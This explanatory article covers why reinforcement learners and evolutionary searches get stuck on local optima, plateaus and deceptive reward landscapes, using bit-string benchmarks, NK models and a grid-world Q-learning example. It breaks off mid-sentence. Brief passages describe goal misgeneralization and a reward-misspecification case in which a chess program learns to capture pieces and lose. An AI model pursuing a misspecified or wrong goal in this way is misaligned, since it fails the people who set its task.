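# Why reinforcement learners settle on short-sighted heuristics, and what helps them learn general models

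## How a learner climbs a reward landscape, and how it can stop too early

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns how to act by trial and error, without being shown the right answers. It tries something, receives a number that measures how well the attempt went, and adjusts itself to make high numbers more likely. Engineers have trained game-playing programs, robot controllers and language models this way.

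A reinforcement learner makes small adjustments and keeps those that score better. Like natural selection, this process can settle on a good solution even when a much better one exists. The learner often stops at a heuristic, a rule that uses part of the relevant information and works in the situations seen in training. The better solution often relies on a global model, an internal representation of how the task works that gives correct decisions across all its situations.

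### Agents, rewards and policies

Sutton and Barto's textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* divides the world into an agent, which learns and decides, and an environment, which is everything else. At each time step, the agent observes the state of the environment and picks an action. One step later, it receives a single number as a reward and enters a new state. In one example, a robot collects empty cans in an office. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or, when the charge is low, go home to recharge. It receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 if its battery runs flat and someone has to rescue it.

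A policy is the rule the agent uses to choose actions. *Efficient Neural Clause-Selection Reinforcement* (2025) gives the usual definition, a mapping from each state to the probabilities of the available actions. The can robot's policy fits in a two-row table, but a policy for Go needs a neural network.

The agent's objective is the return, the total reward it collects from some point onward. Usually later rewards count for less. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, sets the rate:

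return = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

With a discount factor of γ = 0.95, a reward of 10 that arrives on the eighth step counts as 10 × 0.95⁷, or about 7. The value of a state under a policy is the average return from following that policy from there, and the goal of training is to find the policy with the highest value.

### The landscape and its neighbours

The picture of learning as climbing comes from genetics. *The Evolution of Fitness Landscapes* (Parks, Chen and colleagues, 2026) traces it to Sewall Wright, who in 1932 imagined every possible genotype as a point whose height is its reproductive success. Genotypes one mutation apart are neighbours. A population under strong selection moves uphill from neighbour to neighbour, and can get stuck on a low peak because every route to a higher one first goes down.

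In reinforcement learning, policies take the place of genotypes. A reward landscape consists of all the policies a learner could have, the average reward each one earns, and a rule for which policies are one small change apart. People tend to forget the rule. Jones (1995) used the phrase "one-operator, one-landscape" to mean that each way of making changes produces its own landscape, even when the task stays the same. If a search can flip only one bit at a time, the strings 000 and 111 are three steps apart. If it can also flip all the bits together, they are one step apart, and the search no longer has to pass through the strings between them.

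A small change to a policy stored as a table might be a new action in one state, whereas a small change to a neural network slightly shifts weights that many states share. *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape* (2026) gives a minimal example in which one parameter sets the probability of the same action in two states. The action is mildly useful in one state and disastrous in the other, so any change to the parameter that improves the policy in the first state makes it worse in the second. A table with a separate entry for each state would avoid this conflict.

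A local optimum is a policy that no single small change improves, although a better policy exists further away. A plateau is a connected region of policies that earn the same reward, so that reward gives no direction. The two overlap. In the middle of a plateau no single change helps, but a series of neutral changes may lead to an edge from which the reward rises. Where no such series exists either, the local optimum is a trap. (Usage varies: *Combinatorial Landscape Analysis for Dominating Set and Vertex Coloring* (2026) reserves "local optimum" for a point whose neighbours are all strictly worse, and treats flat tops separately.)

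Frank, Cheeseman and Stutz, in *When Gravity Fails*, measured how often flat regions have exits to something better. They ran a search that flips one variable at a time on random logic puzzles with 100 true-or-false variables, and mapped the flat regions where it slowed down. When only one condition of the puzzle remained unsatisfied, about 85% of these regions had no exit. Most regions without exits were small, with a median of 48 states in puzzles with 430 conditions, though some had as many as 10,000. Regions with exits tended to be much larger, and in a few of them exits were so rare that a randomly wandering search could spend a very long time inside. The sample contains only regions that this search method found, so the proportions may not hold for other methods.

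From the outside, a search wandering across a large plateau, where policies earn equal reward, looks the same as one trapped in a local optimum. Rubin and Ringel (2026), in *RLVR landscapes for iterated multiplications can be benign*, observe that practitioners routinely describe stalled training runs as caught in a local optimum. Many of the simplified models they analysed had no such trap, and part of the difficulty was slow drift across plateaus.

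### Parts that depend on each other

Traps arise when the parts of a policy interact, so that the effect of changing one part depends on the state of the others. Geneticists call this epistasis. Two bits are enough to show it. Each column below lists a different set of rewards for the same four strings, and the learner starts at 00.

| String | No epistasis | Sign epistasis | Reciprocal sign epistasis |
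|---|---|---|---|
| 00 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 01 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 11 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Without epistasis, each flip adds 1 to the reward, whichever bit flips first. Under sign epistasis, a change can help or harm depending on what else has changed. Here, flipping the second bit lowers the reward by 1 if it flips first and raises it by 1 if it flips after the other, so the learner can still climb to the top by flipping the first bit first. In the last column, flipping either bit first lowers the reward, so a learner that climbs one flip at a time gets stuck at 00.

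The can robot could easily run into the last case. Suppose it can search a distant corridor full of cans, and can also head home earlier. If it only searches the corridor, its battery dies on the way, and if it only heads home earlier, it collects fewer cans. Making both changes would increase its reward, but a learner that tests one change at a time rejects each of them.

Saona, Kondrashov and Khudiakova (2022) explain in *Relation Between the Number of Peaks and the Number of Reciprocal Sign* that a landscape with several peaks must contain reciprocal sign epistasis, but a landscape with reciprocal sign epistasis can still have only one peak. Changing a third part may offer a way around the dip. The expected number of peaks depends on how densely the parts interact. In the NK model, a standard random landscape that Parks and colleagues describe, each of N parts contributes an amount that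 depends on its own state and the states of K others. With K = 0 there is one peak. For a fixed K above zero, the expected number of peaks grows exponentially with N.

### Deception and parity

Reward can also point the wrong way over a wide area. Deception is the property of a landscape whose slope leads away from the best solution. Yang, in *Adaptive Group Mutation for Tackling Deception in Genetic Search*, reproduces a three-bit example that David Goldberg devised to defeat genetic algorithms, which are search programs modelled on evolution:

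| String | 000 | 001 | 010 | 100 | 011 | 101 | 110 | 111 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward | 28 | 26 | 22 | 14 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 30 |

The best string is 111, but zeros have the higher average reward in every partial comparison. The averages for 0 and 1 are 19 and 11 in the first position, 17 and 13 in the second, and 16 and 14 in the third. A climber that starts at a random string and flips one bit at a time, choosing with equal chance among the flips that raise the reward, ends at 111 a quarter of the time and at 000 otherwise. Longer deceptive strings are harder, and their search times are covered with the other bit-string test problems.

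Parity creates the opposite difficulty, in which partial solutions receive no guidance of any kind. The parity of a string is whether its number of ones is odd or even. Here are the correct answers for three bits (1 for odd), beside two rules that use only part of the string:

| Input | Parity | First bit only | Parity of first two bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 001 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 010 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
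| 011 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 100 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 101 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 110 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 111 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

Each partial rule is right on exactly four of the eight inputs, which is no better than chance. A learner that starts using a second bit therefore gets closer to the solution but earns no extra reward. Parity is an extreme case of epistasis, because flipping a bit always changes the answer, and the direction of the change depends on all the other bits.

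The same holds at any length. *Hidden Progress in Deep Learning* (2022) considers a learner that has to find which k of n bits determine the parity. A guess that includes most of the right bits correlates with the answer no better than one that includes none. With three relevant bits out of twenty, there are 1,139 wrong guesses of the right size, and the feedback is no better for those that are closer to correct.

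Parity is still a simple rule. *Hardness of Learning Fixed Parities with Neural Networks* (2025) points out that Gaussian elimination, the schoolbook method for solving linear equations, recovers the relevant bits from a number of examples only proportional to the length of the string. The examples therefore contain enough information to identify the rule, but standard neural-network training still fails on the parity of all the bits at moderate lengths because it has no slope to follow.

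### Three kinds of short-sightedness

Researchers call agents and algorithms "myopic" for three separate reasons, and a cure for one may do nothing for the others.

The oldest sense of "myopic" concerns what the agent values. When the discount factor γ is 0, only the next reward counts, and lecture slides from Rose-Hulman (2020) call such an agent myopic. The agent may pursue this objective flawlessly and still be short-sighted, because the objective excludes all later rewards.

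An agent that gives weight to distant rewards can also be myopic if it always takes the action with the highest estimated value. If its estimates are wrong because it has never tried the alternatives, it will continue to avoid them. The usual remedy is to make some fraction of its actions random.

The way a method learns can also be myopic. Policy gradient methods shift a policy's parameters in the direction that raises expected reward fastest. DeWeese and Qu (2026) show in *Revisiting Policy Gradients for Restricted Policy Classes* that this direction reflects the effect of changing one action at a time, while following the old policy before and after. These methods can therefore miss an improvement that requires taking the new action several times in a row, even with a discount factor close to 1 and plenty of random exploration.

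### A grid world with a tempting pit

*Q-Learning Lab* (Jueng, 2026) describes a small teaching program in which these distinctions can be calculated exactly. The world is a five-by-five grid. The agent starts in the top left corner, (0,0), and the goal is in the bottom right corner, (4,4). Two cells are walls, and two others, (1,3) and (3,1), are pits. An episode ends when the agent reaches the goal or falls into a pit. The reward is 10 for reaching the goal, normally −10 for falling into a pit, and −0.1 for any other step, and γ is 0.95.

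The agent learns by Q-learning. It keeps a table with an estimate Q(s,a) of the return from taking action a in state s, and after every step it corrects one entry:

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s′,a′) − Q(s,a)]

The bracket is the difference between the new estimate of the step's value (the reward r plus the discounted best estimate for the next state s′) and the old estimate in the table. The learning rate α sets the fraction of this difference that is added to the old estimate. Value estimates spread backwards from the goal through the table, one cell per visit. The agent takes a random action with probability 0.3 and otherwise takes the action with the highest estimated value.

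Under the normal rewards, the shortest safe route takes eight steps and is worth 6.38 after discounting. The agent finds this route when γ is 0.5 or 0.95 but never when γ is 0, which is myopia in the first sense.

Jueng then changed one number, so that a pit paid +5. In all ten runs the trained agent walked into a pit, and every single training episode had ended in one. This looks like an agent exploiting a foolish reward. It was not, and Jueng admits to having misread it that way at first. The nearest pit is four steps away, and going there is worth

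5 × 0.95³ − 0.1 × (1 + 0.95 + 0.95²) ≈ 4.0,

well short of the 6.38 still available at the goal. The agent did badly by the very reward it had. The pits were close and ended the episode, so it never reached the goal and had nothing to send back through its table.

The landscape around this failure is simple enough to compute by hand. Take a policy that reaches cell (2,1) and steps from there into the pit at (3,1). Suppose that from (2,2) it would go to (3,2), on the pit's other side, and from there into the same pit, while the cells beyond already point to the goal. Two table entries now behave like the two bits above:

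| Action at (2,1) | Action at (3,2) | Value from the start |
|---|---|---|
| into the pit | into the pit | 4.00 |
| past the pit | into the pit | 3.42 |
| into the pit | on to the goal | 4.00 |
| past the pit | on to the goal | 6.38 |

Changing the action at (2,1) first only lengthens the walk to the pit. Changing the action at (3,2) first makes no difference, since the policy never goes there. This is sign epistasis, and the policy is a local optimum but not a trap, because a neutral change offers a way out. But the neutral change doesn't increase reward, so the learner has no reason to make it. It has to find the goal by chance from somewhere beyond the pit.

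When Jueng raised the pit reward to +20, the trained agents again ended in a pit in all ten runs, but this time going to the nearest pit was the best possible policy, worth 16.86. This is true for any pit reward above 7.774. In those cases, whoever wrote the reward is at fault, and better exploration would only lead the agent to the pit more reliably. Sutton and Barto warn of the same error in chess, where a program rewarded for capturing pieces may learn to capture them and lose the game.

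The discount factor can also make the pit the best choice. With the pit at +5, this happens when γ is below about 0.85, because the goal is then heavily discounted. An agent may therefore walk into the pit because of poor exploration, a badly written reward or a short horizon, and watching it isn't enough to tell which. Jueng found the cause by computing the best policy for the reward as written and comparing it with the agent's behavior. That takes moments with 25 cells, but nobody can do it for most tasks of practical interest.

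### Why a heuristic survives

A learner can keep using a heuristic instead of a better policy for three reasons. To reach the better policy, it may have to pass through policies that earn less reward, as between 000 and 111 in Goldberg's table. It may also have to cross a plateau, where changing the policy doesn't change the reward, as with parity. The third reason is underspecification, which means that two policies earn the same training reward but behave differently outside training.

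With a drop or a plateau, the heuristic earns less in training than the learner could earn. A change in exploration, in the order of tasks or in the size of the permitted steps may close the gap between 4.0 and 6.38. With underspecification, there is no gap. Suppose a learner has to give the parity of three bits, but its training inputs are only 000, 001, 010 and 100. Parity and the heuristic "answer 1 if there is a 1 anywhere" are both correct on all four. The heuristic is wrong on 011, 101 and 110, but further training on the original four inputs won't reveal the error. Which rule the learner learns depends on its starting point and on which one its architecture represents more easily. Goal misgeneralization, in which an agent competently pursues the wrong goal in new surroundings, is one form of this problem.

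The border is a matter of degree. If one training input in a hundred contains two ones, the heuristic scores 99% and parity scores 100%, so a learner could in principle climb towards parity. Whether it does depends again on the landscape, and noise can easily hide a 1% difference.

What kind of training would leave no room for the heuristic? Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, prove a partial answer. They consider agents that can pursue many different goals, each a chain of up to n subgoals, and that fail at most a fraction δ more often than the best possible agent. From the choices of any such agent one can reconstruct the probability P that a given action leads from one state to another, with an error of at most

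√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If an agent handles chains of 51 subgoals perfectly, the probability of a fifty-fifty transition can be estimated from its choices to within 0.1. The agent's policy must therefore contain a model of its environment, however it was trained. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that act partly at random and see only part of the state. Richens and colleagues also prove that no procedure can recover a useful estimate of the probabilities from the choices of agents that are optimal only for goals due on the very next step. These agents only need to rank their actions, so perfect scores on such goals are not evidence of a model. But the theorem assumes an agent that already succeeds at the long chains, and doesn't establish whether a learner that improves in small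 steps would ever become one.

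## Bit-string problems that mislead a search or give it no signal

Bit strings are the standard test bed for the theory of evolutionary search because mathematicians can often prove how long a search will take to find the best string. Each of the classic problems isolates one obstacle almost completely, which makes it easy to see how much that obstacle slows the search.

### The (1+1) EA and five test problems

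Most of the proofs concern the (1+1) EA, an evolutionary algorithm with one parent and one offspring, which Droste, Jansen and Wegener (2002) studied in *On the analysis of the (1+1) evolutionary algorithm*. It starts from a random string of n bits and repeats two steps:

1. Copy the string, flipping each bit of the copy independently with probability 1/n.
2. Keep the copy if its reward is at least as high as the original's. Otherwise keep the original.

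Each try flips one bit on average but can flip any number, so the algorithm can get from any string to any other in a single step. Randomized local search is the same except that it always flips exactly one bit. The running time is the expected number of tries needed to find the best string.

| Problem | Reward | Expected tries, (1+1) EA | Roughly, for n = 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | number of ones | e n ln n | 1,250 |
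| LeadingOnes | number of ones before the first zero | 0.86 n² | 8,600 |
| Jump, gap k | number of ones plus k, but only the number of zeros if there are 1 to k − 1 of them | order of nᵏ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ for k = 5 |
| Needle | 1 for all ones, 0 for anything else | 1.58 × 2ⁿ | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Trap | number of ones, but n + 1 for all zeros | order of nⁿ | 10²⁰⁰ |

When z bits are still zero on OneMax, each try has a probability of about z/(en) of flipping one of them and nothing else. The wait for an improvement is therefore about en/z tries, and these waits add up to about en ln n tries.

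On LeadingOnes, the reward improves only when the search flips the first zero and leaves the ones before it unchanged. The bits after it are still random, so about half of them are already right when the search reaches them, and the search needs only about n/2 improvements. Randomized local search takes n tries on average for each improvement, which gives the 0.5n² listed in *On the Runtime Analysis of Reinforcement Learning Hyper-Heuristics* (2026). The (1+1) EA takes 0.86n² because it sometimes flips a leading one along with the first zero. The bits interact heavily, since each one adds nothing to the reward until all the bits before it are right, but a single flip can always improve the reward.

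In Needle, every string except the target has the same fitness, so the (1+1) EA accepts every move and wanders until it hits the target. It is slightly worse than guessing because it revisits strings. *Black-Box Search by Unbiased Variation* gives a lower bound for the case where the needle could be anywhere: no search method can average fewer than (2ⁿ + 1)/2 tries.

A search can cross a plateau much faster if the plateau is broken into stages. *Optimizing Epochal Evolutionary Search* (van Nimwegen and Crutchfield, 1998) used 64-bit strings divided into eight blocks of eight, where the reward rises only when the next whole block consists of ones. A population of 200 strings, changing by mutation alone, found the best string after about 500,000 evaluations on average, whereas the (1+1) EA would need about 3 × 10¹⁹ for a Needle of the same length. In the population's runs, the reward stayed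 flat for long periods and then rose suddenly, and some runs took more than ten times as long as others, so a flat curve was poor evidence that the search had finished.

Trap is worse than Needle. The reward leads the (1+1) EA to the string of all ones about as quickly as on OneMax, and from there the only improvement is to flip every bit at once, which has probability n⁻ⁿ. *Exponential Upper Bounds for the Runtime of Randomized Search Heuristics* (Doerr, 2020) points out that nⁿ is also the worst expected time this algorithm can have on any problem, because each try produces the best string with probability at least n⁻ⁿ. At n = 100, following the reward takes about 10¹⁷⁰ times as many tries as blind guessing, which needs about 10³⁰.

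A misleading reward does still contain information, though. *Frequency Fitness Assignment* (2021) describes a search that prefers strings whose reward value has come up least often so far, whether that value is high or low. Trap and Jump are OneMax with its reward values relabelled, so this search solves all three equally fast. It has nothing to work with on Needle, where only two values exist. (Novelty search, which comes up with the mazes, applies a related idea to an agent's behavior.)

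### Crossing a gap of five bits

Take Jump with n = 100 and k = 5. The reward climbs to 100 at 95 ones, drops to 4 at 96 ones, falls further to 1 at 99 ones, and is 105 for the string of all ones. The search reaches 95 ones easily. To go on, it has to flip exactly the five remaining zeros and leave the other 95 bits alone, which has probability

(1/100)⁵ × (99/100)⁹⁵ ≈ 3.85 × 10⁻¹¹,

or one success in 2.6 × 10¹⁰ tries. At a million tries a second that takes about seven hours, and with a gap of ten bits it would take almost eight million years. A search that flips one bit at a time never escapes. Every flip from 95 ones lowers the reward, so for that search the string is a trap in the strict sense.

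The wait depends heavily on how the search makes its changes:

| How the search changes a string with 95 ones | Chance of success per try | Expected tries |
|---|---|---|
| flip one bit | 0 | never |
| flip each bit with probability 1/100 | 3.85 × 10⁻¹¹ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| flip each bit with probability 5/100 | 2.4 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.2 × 10⁸ |
| draw the flip probability at random each time | 5.5 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 1.8 × 10⁹ |
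| mix with a second string whose zeros are elsewhere | 4.0 × 10⁻⁴ | 2,500 |

A flip probability of k/n is the best fixed choice for Jump. It makes this escape 62 times faster, but a try is then twelve times less likely to flip one chosen bit and no others, which the climb to 95 requires. No setting is good in general. *All Constant Mutation Rates for the (1+1) Evolutionary Algorithm* (2026) proves that practically any flip probability between 0 and 1 is the best one for some problem.

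The fourth row is a compromise for when the width of the gap is unknown. Before each try, the algorithm draws a number α between 1 and n/2, with small numbers much more likely, and flips each bit with probability α/n. In the table, the probability of drawing α is proportional to α⁻¹·⁵. The search therefore uses the standard rate (α = 1) in 43% of its tries, so it climbs at most about 2.3 times more slowly than it would at that rate alone, but crosses the gap 14 times faster.

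In a separate paper, Doerr (2020) proved that letting a search give up its best string hardly helps it escape the local optimum of Jump. An algorithm that discards its parents in every generation takes at least as long as its counterpart that keeps the best, apart from lower-order terms in the running time.

The last row of the table uses crossover, in which an offspring takes each bit from one of two parents at random. Suppose both parents have 95 ones and share no zeros. They differ in ten positions, and the offspring has a one in each of these with probability 1/2. The other 90 bits are ones in both parents and stay ones unless they mutate, so the chance that the offspring is all ones is 0.99⁹⁰/2¹⁰.

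Such parents are hard to find because a population tends to fill up with near-copies of one string, and crossover can't repair a zero that both parents have. Opris and Antipov (2026), in *Parent Selection Mechanisms in Elitist Crossover-Based Algorithms*, describe slow theoretical progress on this problem. The first proof that crossover helps on Jump assumed that crossover happens extremely rarely. For ordinary crossover rates, the known bounds improved on nᵏ by only about a factor of n. Their algorithm crosses the two most distant strings in the population and needs at most on the order of k4ᵏ n log n tries. Mutation occasionally produces a more distant pair, and crossover then makes more pairs at that distance, which keeps the population from losing that distance.

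Crossover can help even without a diverse population. The (1+(λ,λ)) GA mutates a single parent, then crosses the best mutant with that parent. An earlier bound on its time to escape a local optimum across a gap of size k is (n/k)^(k/2) times a factor exponential in k. The exponent k/2 is half the exponent for mutation alone. *Asymptotical Analysis of the (1+(λ,λ)) GA Escape Time from Local Optima* (2026) tightens this bound.

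### Deceptive blocks

In Goldberg's three-bit problem, the reward is 30 for 111 and 28 for 000, but a hill climber that starts at random and flips one bit at a time, keeping only improvements, ends at 000 three times out of four. Researchers build larger problems by joining several of these blocks and adding their rewards. With ten blocks, the climber's chance of getting all of them right is 1 in 4¹⁰, or about one in a million. On average, it gets three-quarters of the blocks wrong but still earns 285 out of 300, or 95% of the maximum reward.

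These concatenated blocks are much easier for the (1+1) EA than a single Trap of the same length. In a 30-bit string, turning one particular 000 into 111 takes about 67,000 tries, while solving a 30-bit Trap takes about 30³⁰. The exponent depends on the size of the largest deceptive part, not on the length of the string.

Crossover can combine good blocks that different parents have found. The traditional explanation of why genetic algorithms work, called the building-block hypothesis, is that short, high-scoring patterns spread through the population and combine into longer ones. This requires crossover to cut mostly between blocks, and the pieces of a good block to score well by themselves. The second condition fails in Goldberg's problem. Strings that start with 11 average 15 and strings that start with 00 average 27, so selection removes the parts of 111 before crossover can join them.

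*Schemata Evolution and Building Blocks* (Stephens and Waelbroeck, 1997) derives an exact equation for how the frequency of a pattern changes. When crossover cuts a pattern, the pattern becomes more common if the product of its two parts' frequencies exceeds the frequency of the whole, and less common otherwise. The paper found no general preference for short patterns, and crossover tends to favor long ones when it creates more copies than it destroys.

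### How interactions multiply the peaks

Goldberg designed his blocks to mislead a search, whereas the NK model makes the interactions between its N bits random. K sets how many other bits affect each bit's contribution to the reward. When K = N − 1, flipping any bit redraws every contribution, so neighbouring strings have unrelated rewards.

The number of peaks is easy to derive when the bits form separate blocks of K + 1 that interact only among themselves. A setting of one block is a local optimum if it beats its K + 1 neighbours. All K + 2 rewards are independent draws, so this happens with probability 1/(K + 2). A string is a local optimum if all its N/(K + 1) blocks are, which gives the formula in Hwang, Schmiegelt and colleagues (2017), *Universality classes of interaction structures for NK fitness landscapes*:

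expected number of local optima = 2ᴺ × (1/(K + 2))^(N/(K + 1)).

| K, for N = 20 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 4 | 9 | 19 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected local optima | 1 | 18 | 336 | 809 | 8,666 | 49,932 |

Hwang and colleagues showed that the number of peaks depends on which bits interact with which, as well as on N and K. Early researchers had believed that only N and K mattered. Dividing the bits into separate blocks produces more peaks than choosing each bit's partners at random. In a star-shaped arrangement, where a few central bits interact with all the others, the number of peaks stays finite however long the string becomes.

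Ghafari, Castro Cabrera and colleagues (2026), in *Epistatic strength, modularity, and locus heterogeneity shape the number of local optima*, found a more general rule. They measure epistasis by γ, the correlation between the effect of a flip before and after some other bit has changed. For landscapes in which no group of bits is special and rewards follow a bell curve, the expected number of peaks depends only on N and γ:

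2ᴺ ∫ φ(x) Φ(x √((1 − γ)/(1 + γ)))ᴺ dx,

where φ is the density of the standard normal distribution and Φ its cumulative probability. With γ = 1, every flip has the same effect everywhere, and the formula gives one peak. With γ = 0 it gives 2ᴺ/(N + 1), the same as the NK model with K = N − 1. Grouping the interactions into blocks raises the number slightly. Confining them to a small share of the bits makes it collapse, even if the average amount of epistasis stays the same. The formula also fitted the average number of peaks in measured genetic landscapes, but these had only three to five mutations each, and a block model fitted nearly as well.

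### One peak, but a very long climb

A climber can take impractically long to reach the peak even on a landscape without traps. If there is no sign epistasis, each flip is either always good or always bad, so any climb takes at most n steps. In *Complexity of evolutionary equilibria in static fitness landscapes*, Kaznatcheev (2013) studied the milder kind of sign epistasis, in which only one of two bits changes its effect. He adapted a theorem about the simplex algorithm, a standard method for optimization under linear constraints, to show that on some landscapes with a single peak and no reciprocal sign epistasis, a climber that picks a random improving flip needs a number of steps exponential in the cube root of n. Every string in these landscapes also has an uphill path to the peak of fewer than n steps. The climber misses it because it may later have to undo flips that improve the reward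 now, much as the last digit of a counter changes many times before the first digit changes once.

His other result concerns the NK model with K of 2 or more, and it uses a class of problems that computer scientists call PLS, for polynomial local search. In these problems a computer can quickly score a solution and quickly find a better neighbour if one exists, and the task is to find a solution that has no better neighbour. Kaznatcheev translated a known hard problem of this class, a logic puzzle with weighted two-variable conditions, into NK landscapes in such a way that every climb in one corresponds to a climb in the other. Two things follow:

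- Some NK landscapes contain strings from which every uphill path to any local optimum is exponentially long. This needs no further assumption.
- The NK model is PLS-complete, meaning at least as hard as every other problem in the class. If PLS contains any problem that computers can't solve in polynomial time, as most computer scientists believe, then no efficient method finds even a local optimum on all NK landscapes. That includes methods with large mutations or crossover.

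These are worst cases. On randomly drawn rugged landscapes, Hwang and colleagues expect a climb to be about as long as the typical distance between peaks, so it ends soon, on a mediocre peak. Even so, a learner that has stopped improving noticeably may still be climbing a very long path, rather than stuck in a trap or on a plateau.

### Can one number measure deception?

Terry Jones proposed fitness-distance correlation as a test of how misleading a landscape is. ("Fitness" is the evolutionary term for reward.) It is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the reward R of a set of strings and their distance D from the best string, counted in flips:

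FDC = cov(R, D) / (σ_R σ_D).

Fitness-distance correlation is −1 if reward rises steadily towards the best string. *Deceptiveness and Neutrality* (Beaudoin, Verel and colleagues, 2006) gives Jones's thresholds, under which a problem counts as easy at −0.15 or below and deceptive at 0.15 or above. Between those values, the measure gives little indication of difficulty. Goldberg's block scores 0.32, so it is correctly classed as deceptive. Jones proved that joining copies of a block together leaves the value unchanged, so any number of joined copies also scores 0.32.

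Critics have constructed counterexamples, and the standard test problems already supply some. The values below are for all strings of 100 bits:

| Problem | FDC | Verdict | Tries needed by the (1+1) EA |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneMax | −1 | easy | 1,250 |
| Jump, gap 5 | almost −1 | easy | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| LeadingOnes | −0.14 | unclear | 8,600 |
| Needle | almost 0 | unclear | 2 × 10³⁰ |
| Trap | almost 1 | deceptive | 10²⁰⁰ |

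The gap in Jump contains such a tiny share of all strings that it has no visible effect on the correlation, although every climber has to cross it. LeadingOnes and Needle are rated the same, although their search times differ by a factor of more than 10²⁶. The correlation averages over the whole landscape, but a search visits only part of it. Calculating the correlation also requires knowing the best solution, so it is mostly useful for studying problems that are already solved.

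Beaudoin and colleagues studied how plateaus and deception combine. They built 16-bit landscapes in which the reward pointed either mostly towards the best string or mostly away from it, and varied how many of each string's 16 neighbours had equal reward. With fewer than five such neighbours on average, a genetic algorithm did well when the reward pointed towards the best string and badly when it pointed away. With more than seven, it succeeded about 70% of the time on both kinds of landscape. The plateaus had weakened both the helpful and the misleading slopes. The correlation between reward and distance from the best string was near zero for these landscapes and did not predict the good results.

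### A search that maps the problem first

In *Agentic Algorithm Design*, Lehre (2026) tested whether AI models can invent search algorithms and prove how fast they are. He devised a new deceptive problem, CycleUncover, so that a model could not simply recall an answer from the literature. Its bits stand for points on a ring, in a hidden order, and the task is to select as many points as possible without selecting two neighbours.

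With 100 points to choose from, a selection earns a reward of 1 for each selected point, plus 100 if it obeys the rule. The best answer, every second point, earns 150. A random string almost certainly breaks the rule, and from there the easiest way to increase the reward is to select more points. That leads to the string of all ones, which earns 100 and is at least 50 flips away from any selection that obeys the rule. Lehre proved that the (1+1) EA needs exponential time.

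The model Claude Fable 5.1 produced an algorithm that needs only on the order of n² tries, and the proof checker Lean confirmed the bound. The algorithm selects two points at a time and checks the reward, which is 2 if they are neighbours and 102 if they aren't. It uses this to follow the ring from neighbour to neighbour, assigning the points alternately to two groups, and finally selects one whole group. The two-point strings are poor answers, and the algorithm tries them only to learn which points are neighbours, not to climb towards higher rewards. When Lehre asked the same model for an algorithm and proof without his sequence of intermediate stages, it returned random search.

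### From bits to network weights

The running times above are for algorithms that flip bits and compare the results, so they don't transfer to a neural network trained by policy gradient. One kind of obstacle does transfer, and a policy with 100 adjustable probabilities is enough to show how.

Suppose a policy writes a string of 100 bits, with a separate probability of writing a 1 in each position, and earns the Jump reward with a gap of 5. The gradient for one position is the average difference in reward between writing a 1 and writing a 0 there, while the other bits follow the current policy. If the policy always writes the same 95 ones and five zeros, changing any one bit lowers the reward, so the gradient points toward keeping every bit as it is. For any reward on bit strings, if every single flip makes a string worse, that string is also a local optimum for the gradient, even though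 the steps are now continuous and can change all the probabilities at once.

If all the probabilities start at 0.5 and follow the exact gradient, they rise together to about 0.89, where the average reward is 92.9. Raising them further would put too many strings into the gap, and the average would fall to about 20 before climbing to 105. At 0.89, about one string in 100,000 consists entirely of ones, so a search that only had to find the best string once would finish far sooner than the (1+1) EA. This is roughly why algorithms that learn a probability for each bit can cross such gaps much faster than nᵏ, as *From Understanding Genetic Drift to a Smart-Restart Mechanism for Estimation-of-Distribution Algorithms* (2022) reports. But the gradient follows the average reward, and the perfect string is too rare to offset the many strings that land in the gap. Small differences between the positions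 then grow until the policy always writes the same string with 95 ones.

Having more parameters makes traps rarer in one respect. Ghafari and colleagues find that, for a fixed strength of epistasis, the share of strings that are peaks always falls as strings get longer, because a peak has to be better than all its neighbours and longer strings have more of them. The total number of peaks may still rise. Extra parameters help only if some of them offer a way around the obstacle. They don't create a slope where the reward has none, as attempts to teach parity to neural networks show. The same problem arises in the game of Nim.

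The other big difference is noise, because the (1+1) EA compares exact rewards, while a reinforcement learner estimates them from a limited number of episodes. On LeadingOnes, a single misreading can make the search accept a string whose first bit has flipped to zero, after which the later bits no longer affect the true reward and can drift. *Larger Offspring Populations Help the (1+(λ,λ)) Genetic Algorithm to Overcome the Noise* (2023) attributes this sensitivity to the problem's weak fitness-distance correlation. Doerr proved that even with noise, the (1+1) EA needs at most exponential time, less than the nⁿ it needs on Trap, if ones never lower the true reward and at least a fixed share of the readings is correct.

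Noise also makes it riskier to flip many bits at once. *The (1+1)-EA in Dynamic Environments* (2026) considers rewards in which a one is always better than a zero, but each bit's weight changes at random from try to try. When the weights are uniform between 0 and 1, an algorithm that flips more than about 2.77 bits per try on average stalls far from the best string and needs exponential time to reach it. Once most bits are ones, a try with many flips usually destroys more ones than it creates, and the shifting weights make some of these losses look like gains.

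## Digital organisms and a robot arm: rewarding the intermediate steps

When a task has a long stretch over which the reward doesn't change, the obvious remedy is to reward partial progress. This worked extremely well on the 64-bit strings whose reward rose with each completed block, but there the blocks were already defined as part of the problem. In most tasks, someone has to choose which intermediate steps to reward, and a poor choice can leave the learner stuck at one of those steps or let it earn more reward by doing something other than the task.

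### Evolving a logic function from simpler ones

Avida is a software platform in which short computer programs copy themselves, mutate and compete. *The evolutionary origin of complex features* (Lenski, Ofria and colleagues, 2003) used it to study how evolution produces abilities that need many parts to work together. Each program is a loop of instructions drawn from 26 kinds. The ancestor had 50 instructions, 15 that copied the program and 35 that did nothing. Copying sometimes replaced, added or dropped an instruction. A population held 3,600 programs on a grid, and each new copy overwrote its parent or a neighbour, so programs that copied themselves faster became more common.

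A program ran faster if it could compute logic functions on 32-bit inputs. Each function multiplied its speed by a fixed factor:

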